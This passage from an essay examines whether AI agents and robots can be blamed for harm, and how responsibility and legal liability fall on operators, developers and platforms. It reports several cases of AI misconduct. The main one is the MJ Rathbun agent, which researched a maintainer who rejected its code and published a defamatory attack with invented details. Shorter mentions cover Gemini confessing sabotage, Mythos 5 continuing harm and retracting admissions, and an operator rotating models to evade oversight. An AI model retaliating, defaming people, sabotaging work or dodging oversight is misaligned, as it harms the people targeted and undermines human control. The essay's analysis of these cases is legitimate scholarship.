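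Véliz also makes the practical argument that blaming algorithms would let the people who design and deploy them escape responsibility and would encourage recklessness. This is a good reason for a court or a newspaper to be careful about saying that the machine did it, but it isn't evidence that the machine is blameless.

### The comparison with corporations

People say that an oil company is to blame for a spill, though the company feels nothing. In 2021 the philosopher Christian List used this habit to defend, tentatively, the possibility of responsible machines:

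1. A corporation can be responsible for its acts although it has no feelings of its own.
2. What makes it responsible is that it faces morally significant choices, can form judgements about what is at stake, and controls which option it takes.
3. An AI system could have those same features.
4. So an AI system could be responsible.

Unlike AI agents, corporations consist of people. After a spill, someone in the company can feel ashamed, and Semler notes that defenders of the consciousness requirement may say that this is what makes a corporation a moral agent. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) discusses the work of Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess on corporations. Björnsson and Hess hold that full moral agency may well require a capacity for guilt and indignation, but they argue that a company can have states that work as these emotions do, such as when it admits a wrong, compensates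 the victims and changes its rules. If such states are enough, engineers could perhaps build a machine that has them.

A fine can also punish a company, and its directors can change how it operates, whereas an agent like Mythos 5 has no money of its own and no say in its next round of training. List allows for this difference by suggesting that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody else takes on the liability. For now, the comparison with companies supports blaming Anthropic more than it supports blaming Mythos 5.

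### Whether resenting a machine is a mistake

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the English philosopher P. F. Strawson noted that someone who treads on another person's hand by accident may cause as much pain as someone who does it out of contempt, but normally only the contempt provokes resentment. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another.

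Resentment can lapse because the person has an excuse, such as not seeing your hand before stepping on it. It can also lapse because the other party is a small child or severely deluded, and so outside the relationships in which people demand goodwill from each other. People then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which they manage, treat or train the other party, and may fear it, but don't resent it.

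Engineers routinely take the objective attitude to robots. Whether an injured person makes a mistake by blaming a robot instead depends on what blame is, and Stuart and Kneer set out three accounts of it. On a cognitive account, blame is a judgement that someone deserves a poor moral grade, which a person can make without emotion. On an emotional account, which follows Strawson, blame involves resentment or indignation. On a functional account, blame is a practice with a purpose, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker takes to be mainly making the wrongdoer feel sorry.

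We can grade an agent's conduct without making any error. Resentment can be mistaken, because it involves the thought that the other party showed contempt or disregard, and that thought can be false. The parents in Urumqi would be mistaken to resent a robot for a stored kick, but not to resent whoever omitted the barrier. Resentment of Mythos 5 is harder to call a plain mistake, because the model continued after writing that its target might be real, which can fairly be described as disregard for strangers. But if nothing in the model was capable of regard, "disregard" is only a metaphor. A rebuke meant to make the wrongdoer sorry may change what an agent does next without the agent feeling any sorrow.

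### Apologies from an agent

A person who apologises usually admits a wrong, expresses regret and promises to behave better. An agent can admit a wrong, and the admission may be useful, as when Gemini confessed its sabotage under direct questions. No one can currently verify whether an agent feels regret. Its promise is weak because its next run may start with no memory of it. Mythos 5 often backed away from its admissions even within a single exchange.

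An agent's confession may not satisfy people. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) studied how willing people are to blame or punish a robot that admits its wrongdoing, and found that those who met it through online video might still want to punish it.

An apology can also do harm by satisfying people too easily. A customer who accepts a chatbot's apology for a lost refund may never complain to the shop, which could have paid the refund. If the company in Xiangyang had programmed its robot to bow to the girl it kicked, her mother still would not have had the running logs.

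### If the agent might be sentient

Véliz concedes that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, though she thinks there is no good evidence that they do. Anyone less confident than she is has to consider two kinds of error.

One mistake would be to blame an agent that can suffer and treat it harshly for something it couldn't help. Sentience alone wouldn't make it blameworthy. A dog can suffer, but people don't usually condemn it morally for biting the postman. Evidence that an agent had feelings would therefore be a reason to avoid hurting it, but not enough reason to blame it.

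The opposite error is to excuse an agent too quickly as only a tool. If it understood what it was doing to people and didn't care, calling the harm a software fault would misdescribe the danger and might lead a company to fix the wrong thing. The possibility that an agent is sentient also doesn't excuse its developer or the other people around it, just as a zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open is responsible whatever the tiger feels.

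Much of what needs doing after an injury doesn't depend on whether the agent can be blamed. The operator can take the agent out of service, and the developer can retrain it. Keeping a copy of the original model preserves evidence and avoids an irreversible act if the model turns out to matter morally.

Settling whether an AI is a moral agent might not fully settle whether it can be blamed. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that a genuine moral agent without consciousness would feel no emotions and could not itself be wronged. She thinks this is a reason to prefer human decision-makers in some cases, including those involving relationships and certain forms of responsibility.

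### How people in fact judge machines

Some people do hold robots morally accountable, as psychologists had found before Véliz wrote that people do not feel moral outrage against algorithms. For *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Peter Kahn, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which then wrongly scored the student's performance in a scavenger hunt and withheld a $20 prize. Some students accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In interviews afterwards, 65% held it morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a machine, as IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reported.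 The interviewers used a vending machine for this comparison, according to the *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013).

People sometimes expect different things of robots than of humans. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, about an agent that can sacrifice one person to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human, and blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

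*AI in the Sky*, a later study by Malle's group, used a decision about a missile strike. It suggests that people blame a machine more partly because they less readily see it as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, and so don't give it the justifications they would give a human pilot. If so, some of the extra blame reflects what people think a robot's job is rather than what they think is in its mind.

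Stuart and Kneer tested directly whether people attribute knowledge to robots. They gave 513 Americans a story in which Jarvis, described as a human employee, a company or a robot able to make its own decisions, spreads a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. The story also varied whether Jarvis knew about the danger, and whether many people fell ill or rain diluted the chemical and nobody did. Jarvis's knowledge affected participants' judgments most, and its effect was much the same for the robot as for the human and the company. Participants attributed similar knowledge to all three. When they could say instead that the robot merely "had information", or put "knew" in quotation marks, they preferred those options no more than they did for the human.

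Participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human who is truly responsible. The effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the difference was barely significant when the robot knew of the danger (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

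These findings don't fit well with the earlier *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), in which more than 80 randomised experiments suggested that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. The results probably depend a good deal on the story used.

### Changing the machine's motive

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) came closest to testing whether a machine's motive affects blame. Its five studies used variations on one story, in which someone hacks bank accounts. The first study had 50 participants and the others had about 160 each, all from Britain or the United States. Participants rated how much blame each party deserved, from 0 to 100. These are the averages from the second and third studies.

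| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 47 | 87 |
| The human asks the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides that it wants power, and hacks to get money | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells the human to make money by hacking banks | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks the human to make money, and the human chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

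Blame for the AI rose sharply when it chose the illegal means itself. Giving it a sinister goal as well made almost no difference. This suggests that people care more about whose decision it was than about why the machine made it. But this is only one story, and the AI decided on a serious crime in both versions, so a bad motive might matter more where the act is ambiguous, like a kick at a show. Stuart and Kneer also cite a study in which people blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail through lack of effort than through lack of ability, which suggests that the reason matters somewhat.

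Humans got more blame than the AI for doing the same thing. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) likewise found that people hold a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome when his teammate is an AI rather than another human. In Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, adding the AI's developer to the story lowered people's ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. Participants judged the developer about equally whether it had ignored alarming test results to beat its competitors or had never run the tests.

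How a story describes the AI also affects how much people blame the user. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user had still asked only for money, but their blame fell from 50 to 28. A defence lawyer could get the same effect by showing a diagram of the system.

### What a jury might do

An AI can't be a defendant, so jurors who blame one have to put that blame somewhere else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) tested where they put it, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each divided the fault in two of four invented cases, which included a voice-cloning scam and an agent that deletes a company's data. Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror assigned the AI 65% of the fault because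 it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first".

The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked the participants to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts where the AI had received a share, some of that share went to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company that had deployed the AI. Part of this increase is automatic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, the victim or user still took on extra fault in 26 of 95 verdicts. An injured person could therefore lose money because a juror blamed the AI.

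Jurors who blamed the AI were only slightly more likely to think that AI systems can plan or feel (the correlations were about 0.1). This is weak evidence against the idea that people blame machines because they imagine minds in them, although the questions were about the AI systems jurors used in daily life, not the ones in the cases. All four cases involved unintentional harm, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would respond to evidence that an agent had meant to hurt someone.

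These results don't settle who deserves blame. Stuart and Kneer point out that widespread blame of machines could matter legally even if it is mistaken, and that designers need to know how people will react. But people's blame can be badly misdirected. Nearly two-thirds of the students blamed Robovie, although, according to Time, human operators in another room were controlling it.

The experiments also tell participants facts that a real jury would have to argue about. Stuart and Kneer's story states whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. With Mythos 5, weeks of reruns gave no such clear answer, so two jurors who agreed about when knowledge makes an agent blameworthy could still disagree about whether it knew.

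## The responsibility gap and the people behind the agent

If an AI agent can't deserve blame, an injured person will look to blame the people who built it or set it going. Some philosophers think these people often don't deserve blame either, because each may have a good excuse. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which blame seems due although no person meets the conditions for it.

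### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the existing practice of holding whoever had control of a machine responsible for what it does. The maker tells the buyer what the machine will do, and a buyer who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house with a candle, that is his own fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

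Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker can say the lift has changed its own settings since delivery, and the owner only switched it on. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. These machines learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable even if everyone does their job well.

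In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war and asked whether the machine itself could be blamed. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows they are surrendering, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for the aircraft's choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer who launched the aircraft did not pick the target, and punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer.

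Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee it or had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough foresight or control over a machine that learns and chooses for itself.
3. The machine cannot bear the blame.
4. So when such a machine does harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that morality and law have to change, because society won't give up learning machines. Sparrow, by contrast, thinks an army owes its enemies at least someone who will answer for their deaths, so it should not use a weapon that leaves nobody to do so.

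IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the gap is only as credible as the robot's autonomy, so much depends on what "chooses for itself" means. If it just means that nobody can predict exactly what the aircraft will do, Sparrow accepts that the officer may be responsible, like one who fires long-range artillery knowing that some shells will land off target. But if the aircraft chooses for reasons of its own, it may itself deserve blame. The argument therefore only works for a machine that is free enough to excuse the people around it but not free enough to be guilty. Sparrow expects advanced machines to be like this, and they might be, but few of the agents that have hurt people so far look free enough to excuse anyone.

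### What is missing when nobody is to blame

An injured person may want money, a culprit or an explanation, and may get one without the others. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that a culprit is the hardest of these to provide. Insurance or strict liability can pay for an injury without anyone being found at fault. But people who are hurt also look for someone who deserves punishment, and experiments suggest that they will punish a wrongdoer even when doing so leaves them worse off. As robots cause more harm, people will want to punish somebody more often, and there will often be nobody who deserves it. Danaher calls this the retribution gap.

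He thinks people deserve punishment only for intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so a firm that was merely careless may owe compensation without being a proper target for retribution. Part of the gap he describes is therefore not specific to robots, since it also exists when an ordinary careless driver kills someone. But people do feel a frustrated wish to punish. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix attacked self-driving vans run by a different company, Waymo, throwing rocks and slashing tyres, apparently in retaliation.

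Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem further:

- Culpability: nobody deserves blame, as when an automated car crashes in a way that no one could have predicted or prevented.
- Moral accountability: people can't explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor relies on a diagnosis that she can't account for to her patient.
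- Public accountability: officials can't explain a decision to citizens, as when a private contractor's software wrongly refuses someone's welfare benefits.
- Active responsibility: people don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

The first three concern what happens after the harm, and the fourth concerns what people do beforehand. All four can arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations already had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that each can blame somebody else.

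### Control from a distance

The most common reply is to dispute the second premise. A person can have enough control over a machine without directing each movement, just as a restaurant owner controls what the kitchen serves without cooking it.

Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that people and robots usually act together, with the people in charge. He would decide who is responsible by asking who can start or stop the machine, whose wishes it is carrying out, and who is best placed to watch what it does. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander can control whether a weapon does harm even if the weapon determines the details. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads responsibility through the military chain of command. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that people share responsibility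 for what a medical AI system does.

Holding the person in charge responsible works well when they should have expected that kind of harm. Someone who lets a badly trained dog off its lead beside a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if he couldn't have known which child it would bite. This approach works less well for Sparrow's aircraft if the aircraft had behaved impeccably for years and nobody had any reason to expect a massacre. The officer's launch order was still necessary for the deaths, but that isn't enough to make the officer responsible, because the order for the fuel was necessary too.

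### Whether there is a gap at all

Other critics think the argument shows less than it seems to. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2018 that a gap exists only if blame seems fitting and the people available deserve none of it, or less than the harm seems to call for. They think that when we look closely, we usually find someone to hold accountable or realise that the harm was bad luck, like a child's death by lightning, which causes terrible grief but no responsibility gap.

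In a 2021 paper, Daniel Tigard argues that technology does not create a special responsibility gap, because responsibility comes in several forms. Even if nobody deserves resentment, people can still demand an explanation from the company and criticise and correct the machine's conduct. This is true, though it won't satisfy a person who wants someone to blame. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon suggest that the debate repeats an older one about how much weight to give feelings such as resentment.

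A third group accepts that gaps exist but doesn't find them alarming. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare robots to bridges, which occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable care. They think an accident with no culprit is tolerable if engineers have reduced the risk as far as technology allows and distributed it fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this takes for granted a standard of reasonable care, which engineers have for bridges but nobody has settled for learning machines. The objection is fairly strong for AI agents, whose operators include hobbyists with no training and no standard to follow.

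### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that even if nobody is at first to blame for a harm, someone can choose to take responsibility for it, much as people take on an obligation by making a promise. A doctor whose diagnostic system has harmed a patient through no fault of hers can tell him that she will answer for it, and she then owes him an explanation and perhaps an apology. Trystan Goetze, writing in the same year, thinks that engineers ought to take responsibility in this way because they are so closely connected to what their systems do. Similarly, a decent parent apologises for a window their child has broken, even if no amount of supervision would have prevented it.

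These proposals can give victims a person to talk to, which they badly want. But Kiener's proposal depends on volunteers, and Goetze's depends on people accepting a duty that is easy to ignore. A company can also say it takes full responsibility without handing over money or records, so the victim should ask what the company is committing to do.

### Blame falls on the nearest human

People may also respond to a responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system is involved in an accident, the human nearest to the accident may take the blame, even if they had very little control, and so protect the technology and the company that made it.

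The Uber crash shows how this can happen even when the nearest human was at fault. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and federal investigators also criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In Xiangyang, too, the museum's manager blamed the employee with the handset, although a barrier would have made the kick harmless.

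Elish's warning is a reason to be careful with the idea of control from a distance. A supervisor who has two seconds to override a machine after hours of watching it work perfectly has formal authority over it but no real control.

### The attack by MJ Rathbun

The agent known as MJ Rathbun is a good test of these theories because its victim, Scott Shambaugh, investigated the case himself and published what he found. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an agent on a home computer.

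On 10 February 2026, Shambaugh closed a code change that the agent had submitted. The change answered a request labelled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026), and offered a minor speed improvement. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to vouch for every contribution. Shambaugh had also written up this problem specifically for beginners to learn from, which took longer than fixing it would have.

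The agent then published an 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh, dated 11 February in *Incident 1373* (AI Incident Database, 2026). Shambaugh quotes it at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. It called him insecure and prejudiced, wrote that he was protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it drew lessons from the episode, one of which was to fight back. The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

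The attack did some damage. Shambaugh estimates in his second post that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its version first. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. It retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. Meanwhile, the matplotlib team had decided that the agent's improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

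### What the operator said

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* (2026) reported that the operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment". In a statement reproduced in Shambaugh's fourth post, the operator said the agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

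The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The printed statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for another six days.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a text file that defines an OpenClaw agent's identity. It begins by calling the agent important and adds, "Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not stand down when it is right. Its "only real rule" forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh notes that the file contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. It describes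 a character in plain English, and the agent seems to have behaved like that character.

Shambaugh considered several explanations and put odds on them:

- The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval: 75%. The operator may have written the combative lines, or the agent may have added some, because OpenClaw's standard file invites the agent to revise it.
- The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it: 20%.
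- A person wrote the attack while posing as an AI, or prompted a chatbot by hand: 5%. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, since one study estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from humans pretending to be bots.

The activity record in Shambaugh's third post is his main physical evidence. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. It also researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could. This is strong evidence that a human didn't write the attack, but much weaker evidence that a human didn't order it, because a one-line message telling the agent to hit back would have left the same public trace. The apology and the absence of further attacks suggest that nobody was using the agent to stir up trouble, but the choice between the first two explanations still depends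 largely on the claims of someone who won't give their name.

Most of the missing evidence is private, including the operator's messages, the agent's chain of thought and earlier versions of SOUL.md. The operator claims not to know when two of the most combative lines entered the file. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator has not said which model wrote the attack.

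### What each theory says about the people involved

The theories lead to different answers if the operator's account is true. The "platforms" are OpenClaw, which supplied the agent's software, and GitHub, the site where the agent submitted code and published its blog.

| Theory | Operator | Developers of the models | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias and Sparrow | Not to blame if the attack was beyond prediction and control | Not to blame, unless careless | Not to blame, unless careless |
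| Nyholm and Himmelreich | Mainly responsible, as the person who started the agent and could stop it | Partly responsible, for how readily the model attacks people | Partly responsible, for what they could restrict or remove |
| Köhler and colleagues | To blame for any carelessness; the rest is bad luck | The same | The same |
| Tigard | Owes an explanation and a remedy | Owe an explanation of the model's conduct | Owe an explanation of their rules and settings |
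| Kiener and Goetze | Can or should answer for it, even without fault | Should answer for their own part | Can choose to answer for it |

By the operator's account, the agent had no user, so the table has no column for one. Nobody instructed the agent on that occasion, except possibly by telling it "you respond, dont ask me".

The gap argument fails for the operator. Matthias worried about neural networks whose contents nobody can read and machines too fast or too remote to supervise. SOUL.md is a page of English that the operator could have opened at any time, and a blog post can wait an hour for approval. The operator lacked control because they had told the agent not to ask. It was enough to foresee, without predicting this particular attack, that an agent with a public blog, orders not to back down and nobody reading its drafts might sooner or later publish something nasty about a real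 person.

An operator can rewrite an agent's character, change its model or switch it off. The agent's own account posted a comment arguing the other side, that a boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This would be a good objection if operators had so little control, but the comment is hardly reliable, since it included a claim that the agent had deployed itself. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, the account went quiet.

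Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe four responsibility gaps. The gap in active responsibility fits this case best, because the operator treated the agent's conduct towards strangers as the agent's business. There was also a gap in moral accountability, since the operator could not tell Shambaugh why the agent had attacked him. But there is no reason to think that nobody can be blamed.

Elish's warning applies, unexpectedly, to Shambaugh. For six days he was the only person readers could name, and many of them blamed him. The operator had real control and so was not a crumple zone, but blaming only the operator would let the model's developer off too lightly. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when someone asks through their websites, which suggests that developers can help prevent one.

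### Where the motive changes the answer

Shambaugh calls the choice between a malicious operator and a badly supervised agent "a distinction with little difference". That is right for the next victim, because either one can ruin a reputation with little effort, but the distinction matters a great deal when assigning blame.

If the operator ordered the attack, this was ordinary harassment carried out through an AI agent. The operator intended it and deserves most of the blame. Danaher's retribution gap does not arise, because there is a culprit to punish. The developer is less to blame, though a model that carries out such an order without objecting is still a problem.

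If the motive came instead from the character in SOUL.md, responsibility depends on who wrote that character. If the operator wrote the lines about being a god and not standing down, they chose a quarrelsome persona and gave it a public platform, which is careless at least. If the agent wrote them, the operator is to blame for leaving it unsupervised while it changed, and OpenClaw's makers deserve a larger share of the blame for including the line "This file is yours to evolve" in the standard file. The fact that the agent was playing a part doesn't excuse anyone in either case. Shambaugh remarks that if a man breaks into your house, it doesn't matter whether he is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle.

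The motive could also have come from the model, if its training had taught it to treat anyone who blocks a task as an opponent. The developer would then bear more of the responsibility, and other people's agents running on that model might behave the same way. Investigators could test this by giving several models the same rejection, once with this SOUL.md and once with a bland one. If one model attacked the maintainer under both files, the persona would not explain the attack. The operator would be less to blame for causing it, but just as much to blame for not watching the agent and for leaving it running once the attack was public.

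### Agents whose owner cannot be found

An operator can be held responsible only if somebody can find them. Shambaugh wrote in his first post that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that finding out whose computer it runs on is impossible in practice. Running OpenClaw requires no registration, and joining Moltbook required only an unverified X account. When Shambaugh appealed for the operator to come forward, he had to ask for a unique code posted from one of the agent's accounts as proof, because anyone could have claimed to be the operator.

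A person may be fully to blame without anyone knowing who it is, like a driver who flees the scene, so a hidden owner does not create a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The first label suits a hidden owner because the problem is a lack of knowledge. For the victim, though, the practical result is much the same as in Matthias's gap. Ars Technica's readers knew whom to complain to about the false quotations and got a retraction within days, whereas Shambaugh could only publish his own version and hope people would read it.

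The agent can be as hard to identify as its owner. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, merge and vanish, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models. MJ Rathbun, which switched between models, already partly fit this description.

One remedy is to make agents identifiable. *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers* (Paubox, 2026) describes a draft by the American senator Mark Warner that would require providers to link each agent to its human operator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would also have a federal standards agency choose or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and actions. This would help with commercial agents, but the people who most want to stay hidden can run free software at home and ignore the registry. It would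 affect them only if sites such as GitHub refused to deal with unregistered agents, and even then an agent could pose as a human.

An agent might also have no owner. AI Frontiers raises the possibility of AIs running themselves on poorly monitored computers, with no human in charge. Someone must have started such an agent and may be to blame for letting it loose, but that person could be dead or untraceable, or might have lost control of it years ago. The gap argument is most plausible in these cases.

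The agent has to run on some company's machines and publish through some company's website. Those companies may be blameless at first, like a landlord who doesn't know that a tenant's dog bites. Once a victim shows them what the agent is doing, they can preserve the records and cut it off without settling the dispute over its motives. A company that receives the complaint and does nothing is to blame for the harm that follows, whoever started the agent.

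## Civil liability: who pays the injured person

Someone with a broken wrist needs money for treatment and lost wages, no matter who is to blame. Civil liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Most of it comes from tort law, which lets an injured person sue on her own behalf. She generally has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. One injury may support several claims, each with its own requirements.

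In a hypothetical case, Nadia is choosing a kettle in a Californian shop when a stranger asks the shop's robot to play a villain who guards the kettles. The robot roars that nobody will take its treasure and shoves her into a shelf, breaking her wrist. The stranger leaves, and nobody learns his name. One company made the robot, and another developed the language model that chooses its words and movements. Two weeks earlier, a teenager had asked the same robot to play a pirate, and it had knocked over a display of mugs. The manager swept up the pieces and left the robot running.

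### Negligence

To win a negligence claim against the shop, Nadia must prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. A California Legislature analysis states the state's basic rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. The broken mugs make her case fairly strong, because a careful manager would have responded by turning off the role-playing or putting the robot behind a counter.

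The claim depends on what the manager should have expected and done, not on the robot's motive. But the explanation for the shove can matter indirectly. If a worn motor made the arm jerk, the pirate episode was no warning of that, and the shop may have had no reason to act.

The shop will blame the stranger. Courts usually reject this defence when the stranger did the kind of thing the defendant should have guarded against, and the shop could have foreseen a villain after the pirate.

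Nadia could also sue the model's developer for negligence, although nobody has settled how much care a developer should take. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks such claims can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Opaque software doesn't necessarily defeat a claim. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A court could draw the same inference when a robot shoves a shopper, but it is harder to say who was at fault when a stranger set the robot off.

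### The defence that the AI acted by itself

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

The statute is narrow, since defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and blame other people or organisations. A lawyer who can't argue that the robot acted on its own can use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have predicted what it did. But the statute should stop a defendant from shifting part of the fault to the machine, as some mock jurors did when researchers let them.

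The shop and the developer can still shift fault to the missing stranger, which could cost Nadia money. Suppose her bills and lost wages come to $30,000, and a jury values her pain at $20,000 and puts 50% of the fault on the shop, 30% on the stranger and 20% on the developer. In California, a negligent defendant may have to pay all of the $30,000 if the others don't, but only its own share of the $20,000. Nadia can therefore collect $44,000 from the two companies: the full $30,000 plus 70% of the $20,000. In a state where defendants owe only their own share of everything, she would get $35,000.

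A jury has already divided fault this way between a driver and the maker of an automated system. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) notes that in August 2025 an American jury for the first time found a carmaker, Tesla, liable for a crash involving its Autopilot system. The jury put a third of the fault on Tesla and the rest on the driver.

### The Chaozhou delivery robot

A Chinese court split the cost of a child's injury by a robot between a restaurant and the child's family. In March 2024, a delivery robot in Chaozhou, Guangdong province, knocked down a child under four who was running around the restaurant, cutting the child's left eyebrow. The restaurant paid part of the medical bills and waived the charge for the meal. The family sued for more than 10,000 yuan, alleging that the restaurant lacked safety signs and adequate protection. The restaurant replied that its staff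 had repeatedly told the mother to watch her child.

According to the People's Daily, the court held that the restaurant had not produced enough evidence that it met its duty to keep customers safe. The child's guardian was also at fault for poor supervision, so the restaurant had to pay 50% of the loss. China's Civil Code imposes this safety duty on shops, hotels and other public places.

The reported reasons do not explain why the robot failed to stop. The court held the restaurant half liable because its own precautions were inadequate. Signs, a better route for the robot and staff training might have helped its defence, and the judge, Xie Zefen, has since recommended all three to other businesses. Nadia was only choosing a kettle, so no court would have a similar reason to halve her compensation.

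Families sometimes get more by agreement than a court might award. In March 2026, a boy climbed over a safety cordon in a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong province, and was hit by the leg of a robot doing martial arts moves. Staff had warned people to stay back, but the rental company paid all his medical costs, the Legal Daily reported. An industry source told the paper that rental firms often pay the full cost to avoid disputes and keep clients.

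The Civil Code also covers Nadia's stranger. If a third party causes the harm, the third party pays, and a venue that neglected its safety duty has supplementary liability. A similar dispute could arise from an accident in Wuhan in June 2026, when a robot dog hurt a two-year-old girl's forehead outside a robot shop. Her family said another child was controlling it.

### Defective products

Nadia might also sue the robot's maker for selling a defective product. She wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but in the United States she would have to prove a defect, and the explanation for the shove affects how she would do that.

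If a sensor in this robot was faulty, she can show that the robot differed from its design. If the shove came from role-play, or from a goal that the model learned in training, every robot of that type has the same problem and she must challenge the design. Many states then require her to show that a reasonable alternative was available, such as a separate controller that stops the arms before they hit anyone, whatever the language model writes. California is easier on claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once an injured person shows that a design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

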